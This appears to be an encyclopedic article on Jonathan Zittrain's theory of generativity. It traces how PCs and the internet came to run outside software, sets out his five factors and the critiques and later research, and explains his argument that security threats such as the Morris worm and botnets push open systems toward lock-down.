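# Generativity and control: openness and lock-down in the internet and digital platforms

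## How the PC and the internet came to accept anyone's software

Computers, phones and online services differ in who may add to them. Anyone can write a program for a Windows PC or put up a website without asking any company for permission, while a traditional games console runs only the titles its maker has approved. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in *The Generative Internet* (2006), called systems like the PC and the internet "generative", meaning roughly that they can produce unplanned change because all sorts of people may contribute to them. Zittrain credited this quality with much of their success, but thought it also put them at risk. Scholars, companies and regulators still disagree about how much openness is worth and who should decide. The disagreement goes back to how machines and networks came to run strangers' software.

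### A machine that runs other people's code

Third-party code is software written by someone who is neither the machine's maker nor the maker's partner. Many machines can't run it. A coffee maker that starts brewing at a set time follows instructions, but the manufacturer fixed them in the circuits. Zittrain pointed out that hardware and software are both sets of instructions that turn inputs into outputs, but hardware is hard to change once it leaves the factory. If the designer has the machine read its instructions from something like a cassette or diskette instead, the same machine can do a new job next year. Someone can write the new instructions without ever touching the machine, and its user only needs to know how to load them.

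Operating systems, the basic software that runs a computer's hardware, made programs easier to write by providing ready-made functions that other programs could use. For example, a programmer who wants to print a page can hand the job to the operating system with one command, without knowing how each printer expects its data. The commands that outside software uses to call these functions make up an application programming interface, or API.

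The maker of a general-purpose computer does not have to let outsiders write software for it. IBM's mainframes of the 1960s were general-purpose machines with changeable software, but no independent software industry existed. IBM leased the machine, programs, maintenance and training as one package, according to Zittrain's *Battle of the Boxes* (2008), the first chapter of *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It*. A customer who wanted an improvement had to negotiate it with IBM. The company did not announce that it would sell computers separately from software until 1969, when it was under threat of an antitrust suit. An office could instead buy outright an appliance like the Friden Flexowriter, a typewriter that punched text into paper tape and could type it out again, but could not reprogram it.

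People who owned the hobbyist computers of the 1970s could reprogram them, partly because the makers were too small to do everything themselves. MITS, which made the early Altair computer, could not supply all the circuit boards it had promised, so it left empty slots for buyers to fill later, and other firms began selling boards to fit them. MITS also developed no application software, which left an opening for companies such as Microsoft, according to the online history History of Computer Communications. The first software companies' customers were amateurs, whose role Campbell-Kelly considers underappreciated in *The Shaping of the Personal Computer* (2014). Most people outside the hobby, though, wanted to buy programs rather than write them. The makers' own software libraries were thin, and *The Useful Personal Computer* (2025) describes how outside producers filled the gap with business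 programs and games. The open design therefore also served people who never wrote code, and they soon far outnumbered the hobbyists.

The standard example is the spreadsheet. Apple launched the Apple II in 1977 as a ready-to-program computer with no particular task in mind. When it was switched on, it showed only a blinking cursor. Within two years Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston had released VisiCalc, Zittrain writes in *A fight over freedom at Apple's core*. VisiCalc was a grid of figures in which changing one number updated every other number that depended on it, and it gave businesses a use for the machine. Apple had not commissioned it. According to a passage of Zittrain's book that Rule quoted in *How to stop it* (2008), Apple did not know that VisiCalc was on the market.

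Zittrain drew a general point from cases like this. Companies find products by gauging demand, and someone with an adding machine may not think to demand a spreadsheet. On a PC, a firm could still guess at what people wanted, but a customer could also commission a program, and anybody with an itch and some spare evenings could simply write one. A single hit cannot show how often this works, and nobody keeps a list of the programs that sank. The totals are suggestive, at least. Spending on application software rose from $1.3 billion in 1980 to $63 billion in 2000, and in 2004 the median American software establishment had four employees. (The money was less evenly spread. The 0.2% of producers with more than 5,000 staff took about two thirds of the revenue.)

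Apple had become, more or less by accident, what the industry now calls a platform owner. A platform is a product or service on which others build their own products, under rules set by the owner, which controls the technology and the terms of access. Mobile Opportunity's *A quick history of software platforms* (2009) defines a platform in programmers' terms, as software with APIs on which outside developers can write apps. A complementor is an outside firm or person, such as Bricklin or Frankston, that makes something that runs on the platform or adds to it. Owners and complementors need each other, since more programs make the machine worth more. They also sometimes compete, as when Microsoft and Apple both wrote word processors to sell against other people's.

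### The telephone company's rules

A home computer also needed a way to reach other computers, and the obvious one was the telephone line. In the United States, AT&T owned the telephone network and rented out the phones. Its tariffs, the terms of service it filed with the regulator, forbade customers to attach anything the company had not supplied. History of Computer Communications reports that AT&T applied the ban even to a plastic cover on the directory in a public phone booth.

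The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear a call. About 40,000 were in use in early 1950, against more than 35 million Bell telephones. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) shows that the manufacturer began the legal dispute, although popular retellings have AT&T suing the manufacturer. AT&T had been warning users and sellers, distributors were dropping the product, and in 1948 the manufacturer complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In 1955 the commission sided with AT&T, ruling that the cup made voices harder to understand.

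An appeals court reversed that decision in 1956. Judge Bazelon wrote in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956) that AT&T accepted that a caller could cup a hand around the mouthpiece and mumble, and that a plastic cup did the same thing while leaving the hand free. Either way, only the two people on the call noticed any difference. Subscribers therefore had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

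AT&T changed its rules as little as it could, and the next dispute was over the Carterfone. Thomas Carter's device had a cradle for an ordinary handset and passed the sound to and from a two-way radio, so an executive on the telephone could talk to a crew in the field. AT&T's case against it had some merit. The company argued that it needed control of every part because it had to keep the whole system working. Outside suppliers would blur responsibility for faults and resist any upgrade that made their own equipment obsolete. Commissioner Johnson, writing for the FCC in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), replied that nobody had shown why harmless devices had to be kept out. AT&T could still publish technical standards and bar equipment that did actual harm, but it could not ban all outside devices.

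The struggle over connecting customers' equipment went on for another decade, though people often tell the story as though the network opened that day. AT&T's new tariff let customers connect their own equipment only through a protective device, and the FCC noted that the ordinary dial telephone still had to come from the phone company. History of Computer Communications follows the struggle in detail in *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. In 1973 state regulators reviewed 1,523 problem cases and concluded that customers' equipment was hurting service. Five weeks later the FCC looked at the data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the phone company's. In 1975 the FCC announced a registration scheme that allowed direct connection, with 112 pages of procedures and specifications. A court upheld the scheme in 1977.

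The modem, which lets computers exchange data over a phone line, was the device that mattered for computing. Zittrain argues in *Battle of the Networks* (2008) that if AT&T had won the Carterfone case, the phone network would have carried data only at AT&T's discretion and pace. That is probably right, but the freedom to connect modems was limited. In January 1972 more than 10,000 of the protective devices were in use with modems, and the rule that finally eliminated the devices still required equipment to meet a technical standard.

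### Online services with one author

With a modem, a PC owner could dial into CompuServe, Prodigy or America Online (AOL), companies that ran news, mail and chat on their own central computers. In 1983 a CompuServe subscriber could read Associated Press stories, talk to strangers on a "CB simulator" and play simple multiplayer games. Outsiders could not add new features without CompuServe's approval. The company signed agreements with some outside programmers and publishers, but Zittrain observes that its core functions stayed largely the same as it grew from 100,000 subscribers in 1984 to almost two million in 1994.

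This is odd, because most such services charged by the minute, so anything that kept people online should have made money. Some even let subscribers write programs but stopped other subscribers from running them. Zittrain guesses that one badly written program might have crashed the mainframe everybody shared, or that perhaps managers could not imagine their customers also supplying software.

Hobbyists ran bulletin boards, which were PCs that other PCs could call, as an alternative to the commercial services. In 1984 Tom Jennings wrote FidoNet, software that let the boards phone one another at night and swap messages, and by the early 1990s the network reportedly had 32,000 machines. The system was messy, and if a number on its list was wrong, a computer might call a stranger every two minutes at four in the morning. Zittrain concedes that the commercial services were more reliable, easier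 to use and better suited to most people. He recalls in *The Rise and Stall of the Generative Net* (2008) that informed observers in the early 1990s were betting on which of those services would win, and that hardly anyone in the mainstream was watching the internet.

### The internet's thin middle

The people who built the internet were mostly academics with government funding. They wanted only to connect otherwise incompatible computers, not to sell news or shopping. They split the work into layers, and Zittrain's *The Generative Pattern* (2008) describes a simple version with three. The physical layer, at the bottom, consists of wires and radio waves. Applications such as email are at the top. The protocol layer between them is a set of shared rules for labelling data and moving it along. Someone who writes a messaging program does not have to know whether its users have modems or broadband,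 and an internet provider can speed up its lines without the programmer changing anything.

Engineers draw this arrangement as an hourglass, with many kinds of wire in the lower bulb, many applications in the upper one, and only the Internet Protocol at the waist. As *On the Hourglass Model* (2016) explains, programs above the waist cannot directly access the equipment below it, so they cannot depend on any particular kind of wire. The protocol did not need to change when wireless access points arrived. The waist is thin so that many kinds of network can provide it. In the informal statement of the "hourglass theorem" in *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022), a middle layer that guarantees more can support more applications, but fewer kinds of network can provide it. For example, a guarantee that every message will arrive within a tenth of a second would help phone calls, but it would exclude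 every link too slow to meet it.

The classic rule for what to leave out of the middle of the network is the end-to-end principle, from Saltzer, Reed and Clark's *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). If a function can work completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the two ends, the network cannot provide it alone and should not try to. The paper's main example is sending a file from computer A to computer B. The network may lose or garble some of the file, but A's disk may also misread it, the copying software may have a bug, or either machine may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the first of these problems, so the transfer program has to check the file itself. B reads the finished file back from its own disk, computes a checksum (a short number that almost certainly changes if the file does) and sends it to A. If it differs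 from A's checksum, they start again. With this check in place, a perfectly reliable network would not make the transfer any more correct.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes what went wrong at MIT when programmers relied on the network to protect their data. A chain of networks checked each packet on every hop between gateways, so the programmers assumed transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it sat inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes and corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old printouts.

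The original paper acknowledges that the end-to-end principle has limits. If a network loses each packet independently with probability *p*, a file of *n* packets arrives whole with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the paper's example rate of one loss in a hundred, a file of 100 packets gets through about 37% of the time, but a file of 1,000 packets gets through only about once in 23,000 attempts. Some reliability in the network's lower layers is therefore worth having because it speeds up transfers. Witchel's *End-to-end Arguments in System Design* (2025), a set of course notes, highlights the paper's statement that the argument is "not an absolute rule".

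Zittrain turned this engineering advice into something closer to an attitude, the "procrastination principle". It holds that most problems can wait for later users to solve, so the network should not do anything that its users can do for themselves. This goes further than Saltzer and colleagues, who argued from correctness and cost. It also requires a good deal of trust, which came easily when the network's users were also its designers. CompuServe asked every caller for a name and password first. The internet had no such step, and wrongdoers on it have been hard to trace ever since. It also could not guarantee a steady speed between two points.

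The public could join the internet only after it began accepting commercial connections in 1991, and even then an ordinary PC could not run internet programs. The major PC and operating system companies were in no hurry to fix this, but Peter Tattam, who worked in the psychology department of the University of Tasmania, wrote Trumpet Winsock, which connected Windows machines to the internet. He asked people to send $25 if they kept using it. In the mid-1990s it was the main way for Windows users to get online, and Microsoft later built the same function into Windows 95. A large number of independent websites displaced CompuServe's "Electronic Mall", through which outside merchants could sell to its subscribers. Besides its openness, the internet had the advantage of flat-rate pricing, which a government subsidy had made possible. But the public reached this open network through a PC that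 was also open. If Windows had run only approved programs, Tattam would have needed Microsoft's permission to offer Trumpet Winsock to its users.

Zittrain brought that dependence into the debate in 2006, when he was professor of internet governance and regulation at Oxford and visiting at Harvard Law School. Lawrence Lessig, Mark Lemley, Yochai Benkler and other legal scholars were already defending the open internet. They had turned the end-to-end principle into a demand that internet providers not discriminate between sources or types of data, a position known as network neutrality. Zittrain saw much merit in it but thought it covered only half of the system. Many of these writers seemed to presume that the PC would stay "open", but companies could redesign it or replace it with something closed, and Zittrain expected security problems to make customers want such a change.

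## What generativity means and how it differs from openness

### Two definitions

In 2006 Zittrain defined generativity as a technology's capacity to produce "unprompted change driven by large, varied, and uncoordinated audiences". In his 2008 book he redefined it as a system's capacity for "unanticipated change through unfiltered contributions from broad and varied audiences".

The important new word in the 2008 definition is "unfiltered". A games console maker might invite anyone to submit games and then sell only the ones it likes. Its contributors could be as numerous, varied and uncoordinated as the 2006 definition requires, but their games would not meet the 2008 definition because the maker chooses which ones reach players. The 2008 definition also drops "uncoordinated", and the book allows that contributors may be working together.

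The book is also less optimistic than the 2006 article, which described new and valuable uses. By 2008 Zittrain held that generative systems produce change, which need not be progress. The PC's generativity produced the spreadsheet, but it also produced viruses that wreck PCs around the world. He calls such a virus internally bad because it damages the system that made it possible. By the same test, an installer program that helps other authors distribute their work is internally good. Whether music-copying software is good depends on whether one sides with the record companies.

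The last change was a fifth factor. The article had derived generativity from four, and mentioned only in summing up that new uses should be "easy to distribute". The book made this a factor of its own, transferability. (One passage in the book still refers to "four factors", presumably a leftover from the article.)

### The five factors

Leverage is how much easier a tool makes a difficult job. Band saws provide leverage for cutting, aeroplanes for travel and alphabets for making words. An operating system provides a great deal of leverage because programmers can use its ready-made functions to write powerful programs, including viruses, in a few lines of code.

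Adaptability is how readily people can turn a tool to new uses. A ploughshare can plant many kinds of seed but makes a poor doorstop, while writing paper can also wrap fish. Zittrain reckons that one could count the kinds of uses for an aeroplane on two hands, but not those for electricity or plastic. The uses that matter most are those the makers did not foresee, a view he seems to have settled on only after his 2006 article. There he ranked a Swiss Army knife above an ordinary knife because it could do more things, but by 2008 he was pointing out that many of its tools are highly specialised.

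Ease of mastery covers both learning to use a technology and learning to change it, and a technology can be easy in one way and hard in the other. For example, many people can drive a car, but few can rebuild its engine. Aeroplanes are hard to fly and harder to modify, and a mistake in modifying one can injure someone. Paper aeroplanes are simple enough for small children to make. A beginner can put a pencil to use within a minute, and an artist as skilled as Leonardo still found it useful.

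Accessibility is how easily people can get hold of a technology and the information they need to master it. Price, taxes, regulation and secrecy all reduce it. Cars are moderately accessible, because they are expensive and the government can take away a driver's licence. A PC can be very accessible to an owner who can start writing new code with a few keystrokes, but the same PC is not accessible at all to customers in a shop when it runs in a "kiosk mode" that cycles through slides they cannot interrupt.

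Transferability is how easily one person's change reaches other people, especially those who could not have made it themselves. Zittrain's example of low transferability is the 75-in-1 Electronic Project Kit. Someone who builds a new gadget from the kit can share it only if the other person wires up another kit the same way. A program can reach tens of millions of machines in moments.

These factors often reinforce one another, and Zittrain claims that a serious lack of any one usually makes a technology much less generative, however strong the others are. Wood and a saw, for instance, are powerful and adaptable, but most people who can make a birdhouse cannot build a boat, much less pass one on. However, a technology that is hard to master can still be generative if a small but varied group of experts shares its work with everyone else. The PC depends on such a group, because most PC owners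 never write a program.

Windows, Lego and TiVo show how the factors combine. TiVo, a television recorder that appeared in 1998, is one of what Zittrain calls "tethered appliances", devices that stay in contact with their makers and that only the makers can change. In the table, Z marks a rating that Zittrain gave in words. Most of his remarks in the Windows column are about PCs in general. The unmarked ratings are based on his definitions and cover points he left open.

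| Factor | Windows PC | TiVo | Lego bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | High (Z) | High (Z) | Low (Z) |
| Adaptability | High (Z) | Low (Z) | High (Z) |
| Ease of mastery | Medium (Z) | Easy to use, very hard to modify | High (Z) |
| Accessibility | High (Z) | Low (Z) | High |
| Transferability | High (Z) | Low | Low to medium |

TiVo's transferability is low because an owner who managed to alter one box could not make the same change work on other people's boxes. Lego is accessible because anyone can buy it and build without permission. A builder can write instructions for a model, but the next person still has to assemble it by hand, as with the electronics kit.

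Openness depends on who may contribute, and corresponds roughly to accessibility. Generativity also depends on how much the contributions can do and how far they can spread. Lego shows the difference clearly. Nobody reviews what a child builds, so Lego is about as open as a product can be. Its generativity is limited mainly by its leverage, because even a brilliant Lego model is mostly good for playing with.

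Lego later added some leverage by selling a set of programmable blocks with small engines inside. Adults made up 70% of the market, and they quickly hacked the engines and improved them. The company took more than a year to decide that this was good. This is a single case with no comparison, but it is what we would expect from the five factors.

### Free software, affordances and the commons

Windows is closed-source but generative. The programmer and campaigner Richard Stallman defines free software as software that anyone may run, study, change and pass on. Windows does not qualify, because Microsoft does not regularly give outsiders its source code, the human-readable text of the program. But its APIs let programmers rework nearly any part of what the PC does, and give outside programs ready access to printers, cameras and storage. Zittrain notes that one could even run Linux, the best-known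 free operating system, on top of Windows.

TiVo is the reverse case. It runs on Linux, whose public code programmers can study and rewrite, but it is nearly impossible for owners to make the recorder run any software except what TiVo has designated.

Zittrain concluded that the argument over whether outsiders should be able to modify an operating system's source code was "secondary". He may have slightly overstated this, since he explains in the same article that most PC operating systems evolved slowly because they were closed to significant outside innovation. Still, programmers could work around much of this limitation by writing applications.

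"Affordances" is a term from psychology and design for the actions that an object or setting makes possible, though designers now often use it for the actions people are likely to notice. A ball affords throwing, while a link without an underline is poorly afforded because readers may not realise they can click it. Zittrain sees two differences from generativity. Affordance theory considers one object at a time, whereas generativity concerns how a whole system changes as one group's uses spread to others. Recent versions of the theory also advise designers to anticipate what people will do and shape the object to suit, which is good advice for making an appliance. But the two ideas can work together. *Configurations of Affordances and Generativity in Digital Platforms* gives the example of ARKit, Apple's toolkit for apps that overlay graphics on the real world. ARKit provides new affordances,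 and generativity arises when developers share what they know and produce novel apps.

Theories of the commons are about resources that many people may use without asking an owner. Some theorists treat the internet as an "innovation commons", and others make an economic case for infrastructure without gatekeepers. Creative Commons licences apply the idea to culture. Copyright covers a new work automatically, so the licences let authors announce what others may do with it. Zittrain agrees with much of this but makes the same complaint he made about network neutrality, that the arguments tend to stop "where the network cable does".

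### Innovation and participation

Zittrain says that appliances can be safer, more effective and easier to master than generative tools for a particular job, and that a Swiss Army knife, for example, is a fairly poor knife. But he claims two benefits for generative systems, innovation and participation.

His case for innovation draws on two business scholars. Clayton Christensen studied the makers of hard disk drives and found that market leaders quickly adopted "sustaining" innovations, which improved their existing products, but fell behind on "disruptive" ones, which offered established customers less and at first appealed only to small new markets. The disruptive products were not technically difficult and often used off-the-shelf parts. The leaders neglected them because managers focused on their largest and most profitable customers.

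Eric von Hippel collected examples of inventions by users. Farmers built a portable irrigation system from a bicycle-like contraption and plastic pipe. A paramedic put IV bags of water in his knapsack so he could drink while cycling. Manufacturers later adopted both ideas. Von Hippel's studies found that a fifth of mountain bikers modify their bikes and the same share of surgeons tinker with their instruments. In his model, users try things out before there is widespread demand, and firms then refine and sell what catches on.

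Zittrain needs evidence that generative systems yield more good ideas, but Christensen's and von Hippel's work shows only that big firms miss good ideas and that users have some. Christensen's upstarts were companies in the disk drive business, not amateurs building on an open platform. Von Hippel's inventors were often amateurs, but Zittrain himself remarks that most of them were not working with particularly generative materials.

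He supports that further step with reasoning and cases. He argues that generative systems make it easier to try something, so they let in people who do not intend to compete. IBM and Microsoft's operating system OS/2 cost billions of dollars before it was cancelled, while two students wrote Mosaic, the first graphical web browser for PCs, in three months. The comparison is a bit unfair, because a browser is a much smaller job than an operating system. A better case comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu's work on mobile phones. Carriers that controlled the handsets removed call timers, which were trivial to provide and which customers wanted for tracking their minutes. Competition between carriers did not bring the timers back.

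Video games are a difficult case for Zittrain's argument. He calls PCs viable substitutes for consoles, but a footnote gives 2003 sales of $5.8 billion for console and portable games against $1.2 billion for PC games. Because of piracy, these figures probably understate how much people played PC games. Still, the console market was doing well even though console makers approved every title. Zittrain also admits that AT&T might eventually have invented the answering machine on its own. He had no statistical comparison of open and closed platforms, and researchers produced those only later.

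Zittrain considers participation a separate benefit, worth having even if nothing useful comes of it. He thinks a good life includes chances to make things, work with others and express oneself. John Stuart Mill had defended unusual ways of living partly because some of them turn out to be improvements, but also because the life that suits one person can crush another. Yochai Benkler similarly preferred a society whose members make their own songs and stories to one that buys them from Hollywood. These arguments rest on a judgement about what makes a life good, and Zittrain concedes that people who demand proof "may not be easy to persuade". The judgement still matters in practice, because a company that opened its platform to fifty excellent professional studios and nobody else might do very well on innovation but would offer most people no way to take part.

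### Recursive generativity

Zittrain argues that participation is open to more than the few people who can program, because openness at one layer of a system can produce openness at the layer above. He calls this "recursive generativity". The idea extends the internet's hourglass model upwards, from technology to content and then to social life.

Wikipedia is his main example. Tim Berners-Lee could put the web on the internet without anyone's approval, and his markup language was simple enough that people with little technical knowledge built websites. In 1995 a software consultant, Ward Cunningham, set up a site whose visitors could edit its pages, and called it a wiki. A few hundred people used it to discuss programming. Cunningham's wiki inspired the founding of Wikipedia in 2001, and people who know nothing about code now write encyclopedia articles there.

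The layers do not strictly depend on each other. CompuServe's subscribers could post unscreened comments on any subject in its forums, although they could not change the software that ran them. Microsoft's blogging service, MSN Spaces, was just as closed, but people could still use a blog there for almost anything, from political argument to the search for a lost camera. Zittrain accepts that CompuServe faced no technical obstacle to inviting its subscribers to write something like Wikipedia. He claims only that generativity at one layer is often the best recipe for generativity at the next. Only CompuServe could have built a wiki on its service, so someone at the company would have had to think of it.

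### Is generativity a property or an outcome?

Critics used the CompuServe example. The Internet Governance Project, a group of scholars who study internet policy, praised much of the book in a June 2008 review but told readers they could probably skip the chapter on generativity.

The Internet Governance Project objected that Zittrain uses "generativity" in two ways. Sometimes it is a property of tools, as in a table that sorts hammers, duct tape and Lego by how generative they are, and sometimes it is a feature of the relations between tools and people. If a generative system can sit on top of a non-generative platform, the platform's design can't determine whether the system is generative. The group therefore called generativity a dependent variable, meaning a result that needs explaining rather than a cause. It added that "it is really the human mind that is generative, not tools", and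 that politics, economics and history do most to determine whether people get to use their creativity.

North Korea builds radios that receive only official broadcasts, which Zittrain considered the ultimate tethered appliance. The Internet Governance Project replied that a one-party state controlled the airwaves, the transmitters and the programmes as well as the radios, and that escaping such a system has little to do with receiver design. It also concluded that generativity is too fuzzy a goal for lawmakers, and that the concept does not help them decide how much of anything else to give up for it.

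Arguments about generativity can also be circular. Someone who calls the PC generative because so much unexpected software appeared on it cannot then use its generativity to explain why the software appeared.

The best reply is to separate a technology's capacity from what people make with it. Just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it, we can check whether a device runs unapproved code, what its programming tools cost and how easily copies spread before anyone has made anything with it. A desktop PC running Linux lets its owner add whatever they want, while a TiVo, which also runs Linux, does not. The two owners may be equally inventive and live under the same laws, so in this case the design makes the difference. Zittrain also considered people, writing that contribution depends on "both technological design and social behavior". In a separate essay, he paired tools such as wikis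 with the customs and law that get people to take part.

Later scholars have made the same separation more carefully. *Untangling Generativity* (Eck and Uebernickel, 2016) distinguishes "generative properties", the features of digital products and their social setting that invite creativity, from "generative patterns", the sequences of events that lead to unanticipated change. *Generativity* (Thomas and Tee, 2021) reviews the management literature and divides the concept into seven components. These separate a system's architecture, governance and community from its outcomes, and another component covers feedback.

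So generativity is not merely an outcome, but the charge that it is vague is mostly right. Zittrain gives no scale for any of the five factors and no rule for trading one off against another, and he expects people to disagree about particular examples. "Unanticipated" is also vague, because it depends on whose expectations count and when.

To measure generativity usefully, a researcher would have to score a system's design before looking at the results. For a phone, she could record how much money, time and permission an outsider needs to get a finished program running on a stranger's phone. She would then separately count the programs people made, including harmful ones, and compare them with the uses the manufacturer had stated beforehand. She would also have to specify which layer of the system she was scoring, since CompuServe would score well for conversation and badly for software.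 To learn anything about causes, she would need to follow one system through a change in its rules, or compare two systems that differ in little besides their rules.

### How information-systems researchers redefined the term

The psychologist Erik Erikson used the word "generativity" in 1950 for a part of human development, and Noam Chomsky wrote of generative grammars in 1965. *Modeling the Evolution of Generativity and the Emergence of Digital Ecosystems* (Woodard and Clemons, 2014) traces the term's use for technology mainly to Zittrain. The term entered information-systems research, which studies how organisations use computing, through two articles in 2010.

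To learn how systems become generative, Woodard and Clemons simulated designers putting products together. A product in their models is typically a string of ones and zeros, each standing for the state of one component. Components interact to provide functions, and the computer usually assigns each function's value at random. The designers cannot evaluate every combination, so they choose whichever available change they expect to be worth the most. Shared "core" components and reusable parts emerged even though no designer had planned them. This partly supports the Internet Governance Project's point, since features that make a system generative can themselves be outcomes. However, the evidence comes from a simulation, and Woodard and Clemons say the field is a long way from knowing the necessary and sufficient conditions for generativity.

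As more people used the term, its meaning spread. Eck, Uebernickel and Brenner, in *The Generative Capacity of Digital Artifacts*, found senses ranging from a philosophical idea about causes to the plain creation of a solution. They also found that scholars universally regard innovation as the goal, which leaves little room for participation as a good in itself. Pauli (2021), in *Pins on the Map*, reported that researchers were still criticising the concept as fuzzy. The distinction from openness has survived, at least. According to Zou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *生成性* ("Generativity"), one influential account treats generativity, openness and affordance as three separate foundations of digital innovation. Zou and colleagues add that writers now use generativity to explain products such as ChatGPT. (The "generative" in "generative AI" means that a model produces text or images, which is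 a different matter from whether outsiders may build on it.)

*Extended Generativity Theory on Digital Platforms* (Fürstenau, Baiyere and colleagues, 2023) sorts research on generativity into two views. In the product view, a platform is generative when it gains new kinds of components and functions. The iPhone, for example, became a games machine once its app store offered games. In the social interaction view, a platform is generative when more outsiders help develop it and work out with the owner's programmers what it should do.

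Fürstenau and colleagues then measured both at six online shopping companies, including eBay, Zalando and Rakuten, which had published some of their software on the code-sharing site GitHub. For the product view, they sorted the published components into 22 categories and tracked additions every month from 2013 to 2020. For the social view, they counted active forks, which are copies of the code that other developers make and keep changing. They measured growth by the number of monthly visitors to the shopping sites. Their statistical model predicted each of the three quantities from the past values of all three.

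Increases in components and forks both tended to come before increases in visitors, as the usual account of generativity holds. But increases in visitors also came before increases in components, and outside involvement levelled off as the number of visitors grew. The evidence was stronger for growth coming first. Tests of whether growth helped to predict generativity were significant at the 5% level or better, while tests of the reverse reached only the 10% level. These tests show only which change tends to come first, so they do not establish a cause. Some of the numbers were also tiny. Otto, a German retailer, averaged about one active fork every three months.

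Counting new components separates generativity from growth in users, but it does not capture two key words in Zittrain's definition, "unfiltered" and "unanticipated." The components were in the companies' own GitHub accounts, so the count does not single out unfiltered work by outsiders. It also includes new components whether or not anyone had anticipated them.

Researchers have changed how they use the word "generativity". For Fürstenau and colleagues, a platform owner keeps the right to control contributions, and its main challenge is choosing how open to be. In that sense, Apple's app store is generative even though Apple reviews the apps. Under Zittrain's 2008 definition, the review makes the store less generative, however many apps Apple approves.

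## Zittrain's argument that generative systems provoke their own lock-down

Zittrain expected most of the pressure to close the PC to come from the people who used it. Software companies stood to gain from more control, and governments would have welcomed it, but Zittrain thought neither would get far while customers went on buying machines that ran anything. If customers began to want lock-down, the balance would tip. (Lock-down is a change in a device, network or service after which outsiders can add to it only with its controller's permission, or not at all.)

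### The argument in seven steps

Zittrain built the argument up over the 2006 article and several chapters of the 2008 book. Put as strongly as possible, it goes like this:

1. A PC runs code written by anyone, and the internet can deliver that code from anywhere. Outsiders therefore make useful things that no company would have planned.
2. The same openness lets in harmful code. Neither the computer nor its owner can reliably tell a good program from a bad one in advance.
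3. Success makes the problem worse. It brings in millions of users who know little about computers, and it gives criminals a reason to attack them.
4. These users come to depend on their machines for letters, accounts and work. A crash that amused a hobbyist is a crisis for them, so they start to care more about stability than about new software.
5. When they next buy a device, they remember the viruses they have had, but they cannot weigh inventions that nobody has made yet. Each purchase may be sensible, but together the purchases shrink the audience for outside software.
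6. Vendors are happy to sell stability, because the control that provides it also lets them charge for access. Regulators have been unwilling to force such a change, but they can make use of it once it has happened.
7. Most people end up with devices that only the maker can change, PCs that run only approved programs, and services that run on a company's own computers. Outsiders can no longer easily reach the public, and innovation slows.

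In Zittrain's account, only the virus writers have to behave badly for generative systems to be locked down. He still held this view seven years after the book, when he described the PC and the internet in *The Future of the Internet* (2015) as vulnerable to security problems "brought about by their very successes".

The argument depends most on step 5. If people value openness, we would normally expect them to pay for it and companies to supply it. Zittrain answered that buyers may consistently undervalue uses they cannot foresee, which he called a degree of market failure. He also pointed out that the owner of an infected PC may not care that it is sending spam to strangers. But this second failure works against lock-down, because people who don't suffer all the harm from their own insecurity will be slow to pay for a cure, including a locked-down one.

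In *Strategies for a Generative Future* (2008), Zittrain wrote that people who stood to lose from what others did online would keep pushing for change, regardless of security problems. In 2002, for example, American lawmakers proposed a bill that would have required hardware and software for digital media to comply with copyright restrictions. It did not pass, but Zittrain saw it as a warning. He worried that market demand for security would bring about much of the same result without any law.

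Engineers would find it hard to fix the security problem while leaving the openness alone, and the telephone network shows why. In the early 1970s some callers found that a toy whistle from boxes of Cap'n Crunch cereal could produce a tone of 2,600 hertz, which AT&T's equipment used to signal that a line was idle. They dialled a toll-free number, blew the whistle, dialled somewhere else and paid nothing. AT&T ended the trick by moving its control signals off the channel that carried voices. CompuServe had a similar separation, since its subscribers' computers exchanged data with it but did not run programs from it. The internet cannot separate programs from other data in this way without losing most of its usefulness, because people use the same connection to read the news and to install new software.

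Switching from Windows to a Mac or Linux does not solve the problem either. Those systems have flaws too, and any machine that runs whatever its owner chooses will also run harmful software that the owner chooses by mistake.

### The security evidence

Zittrain's main historical case, told at length in *Cybersecurity and the Generative Dilemma* (2008), is the Morris worm. On November 2, 1988, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program that copied itself from one internet computer to the next. It got in through a flaw in a common email program or by guessing passwords from a list of 432 likely ones. Within a day it had reached an estimated 5 to 10% of the 60,000 or so machines on the internet. Morris said he had wanted to count the machines. Administrators noticed the worm because a bug made the copies multiply until the machines slowed drastically, and without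 that bug it might have gone undetected for months.

The response was mild. Engineers urged people to install security fixes and called for better ethics among young programmers, and the Defense Department funded a centre, CERT/CC, to track threats. For years this seemed to be enough. Zittrain admits that strikingly few really disruptive attacks followed, and says the main reason was that nobody made money from viruses. He adds that most hackers disapproved of destruction, that professional staff looked after many of the connected machines, and that home users dialled in only for short periods, which limited their exposure.

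By the middle of the 2000s all of these protections were weakening. Criminals had learned to hijack PCs and link them into "botnets", groups of machines controlled remotely, usually without their owners noticing. They used botnets to send spam, or to flood a gambling site with traffic until its owners paid them to stop. In a 2003 experiment, a researcher connected a PC to the internet and made it look as if it would pass on mail for strangers. Spammers found it within ten hours. Sixty-six hours later they had tried to send 229,468 different messages through it, to more than 3.3 million addresses. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected about 120,000 Microsoft servers, 90% of the type it attacked, in ten minutes.

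Zittrain also relied on totals, which are weaker evidence. The number of incidents reported to CERT/CC roughly doubled every year from 1997 to 2003, a rise of about 64 times, and then the centre stopped counting. But reports would have risen anyway as more computers came online. Estimates of the number of hijacked PCs varied widely. One put it at 100 to 150 million in early 2007, a quarter of all computers on the internet. The head of a company that fought botnets guessed 30 million, and the security firm Symantec had found 6.7 million active ones in a scan. Some of these sources sold protection against hijacking. The legal scholar Paul Ohm warned at the time that frightening stories about a few hackers could lead to overbroad policy, and said that many breaches came from stolen laptops and careless businesses.

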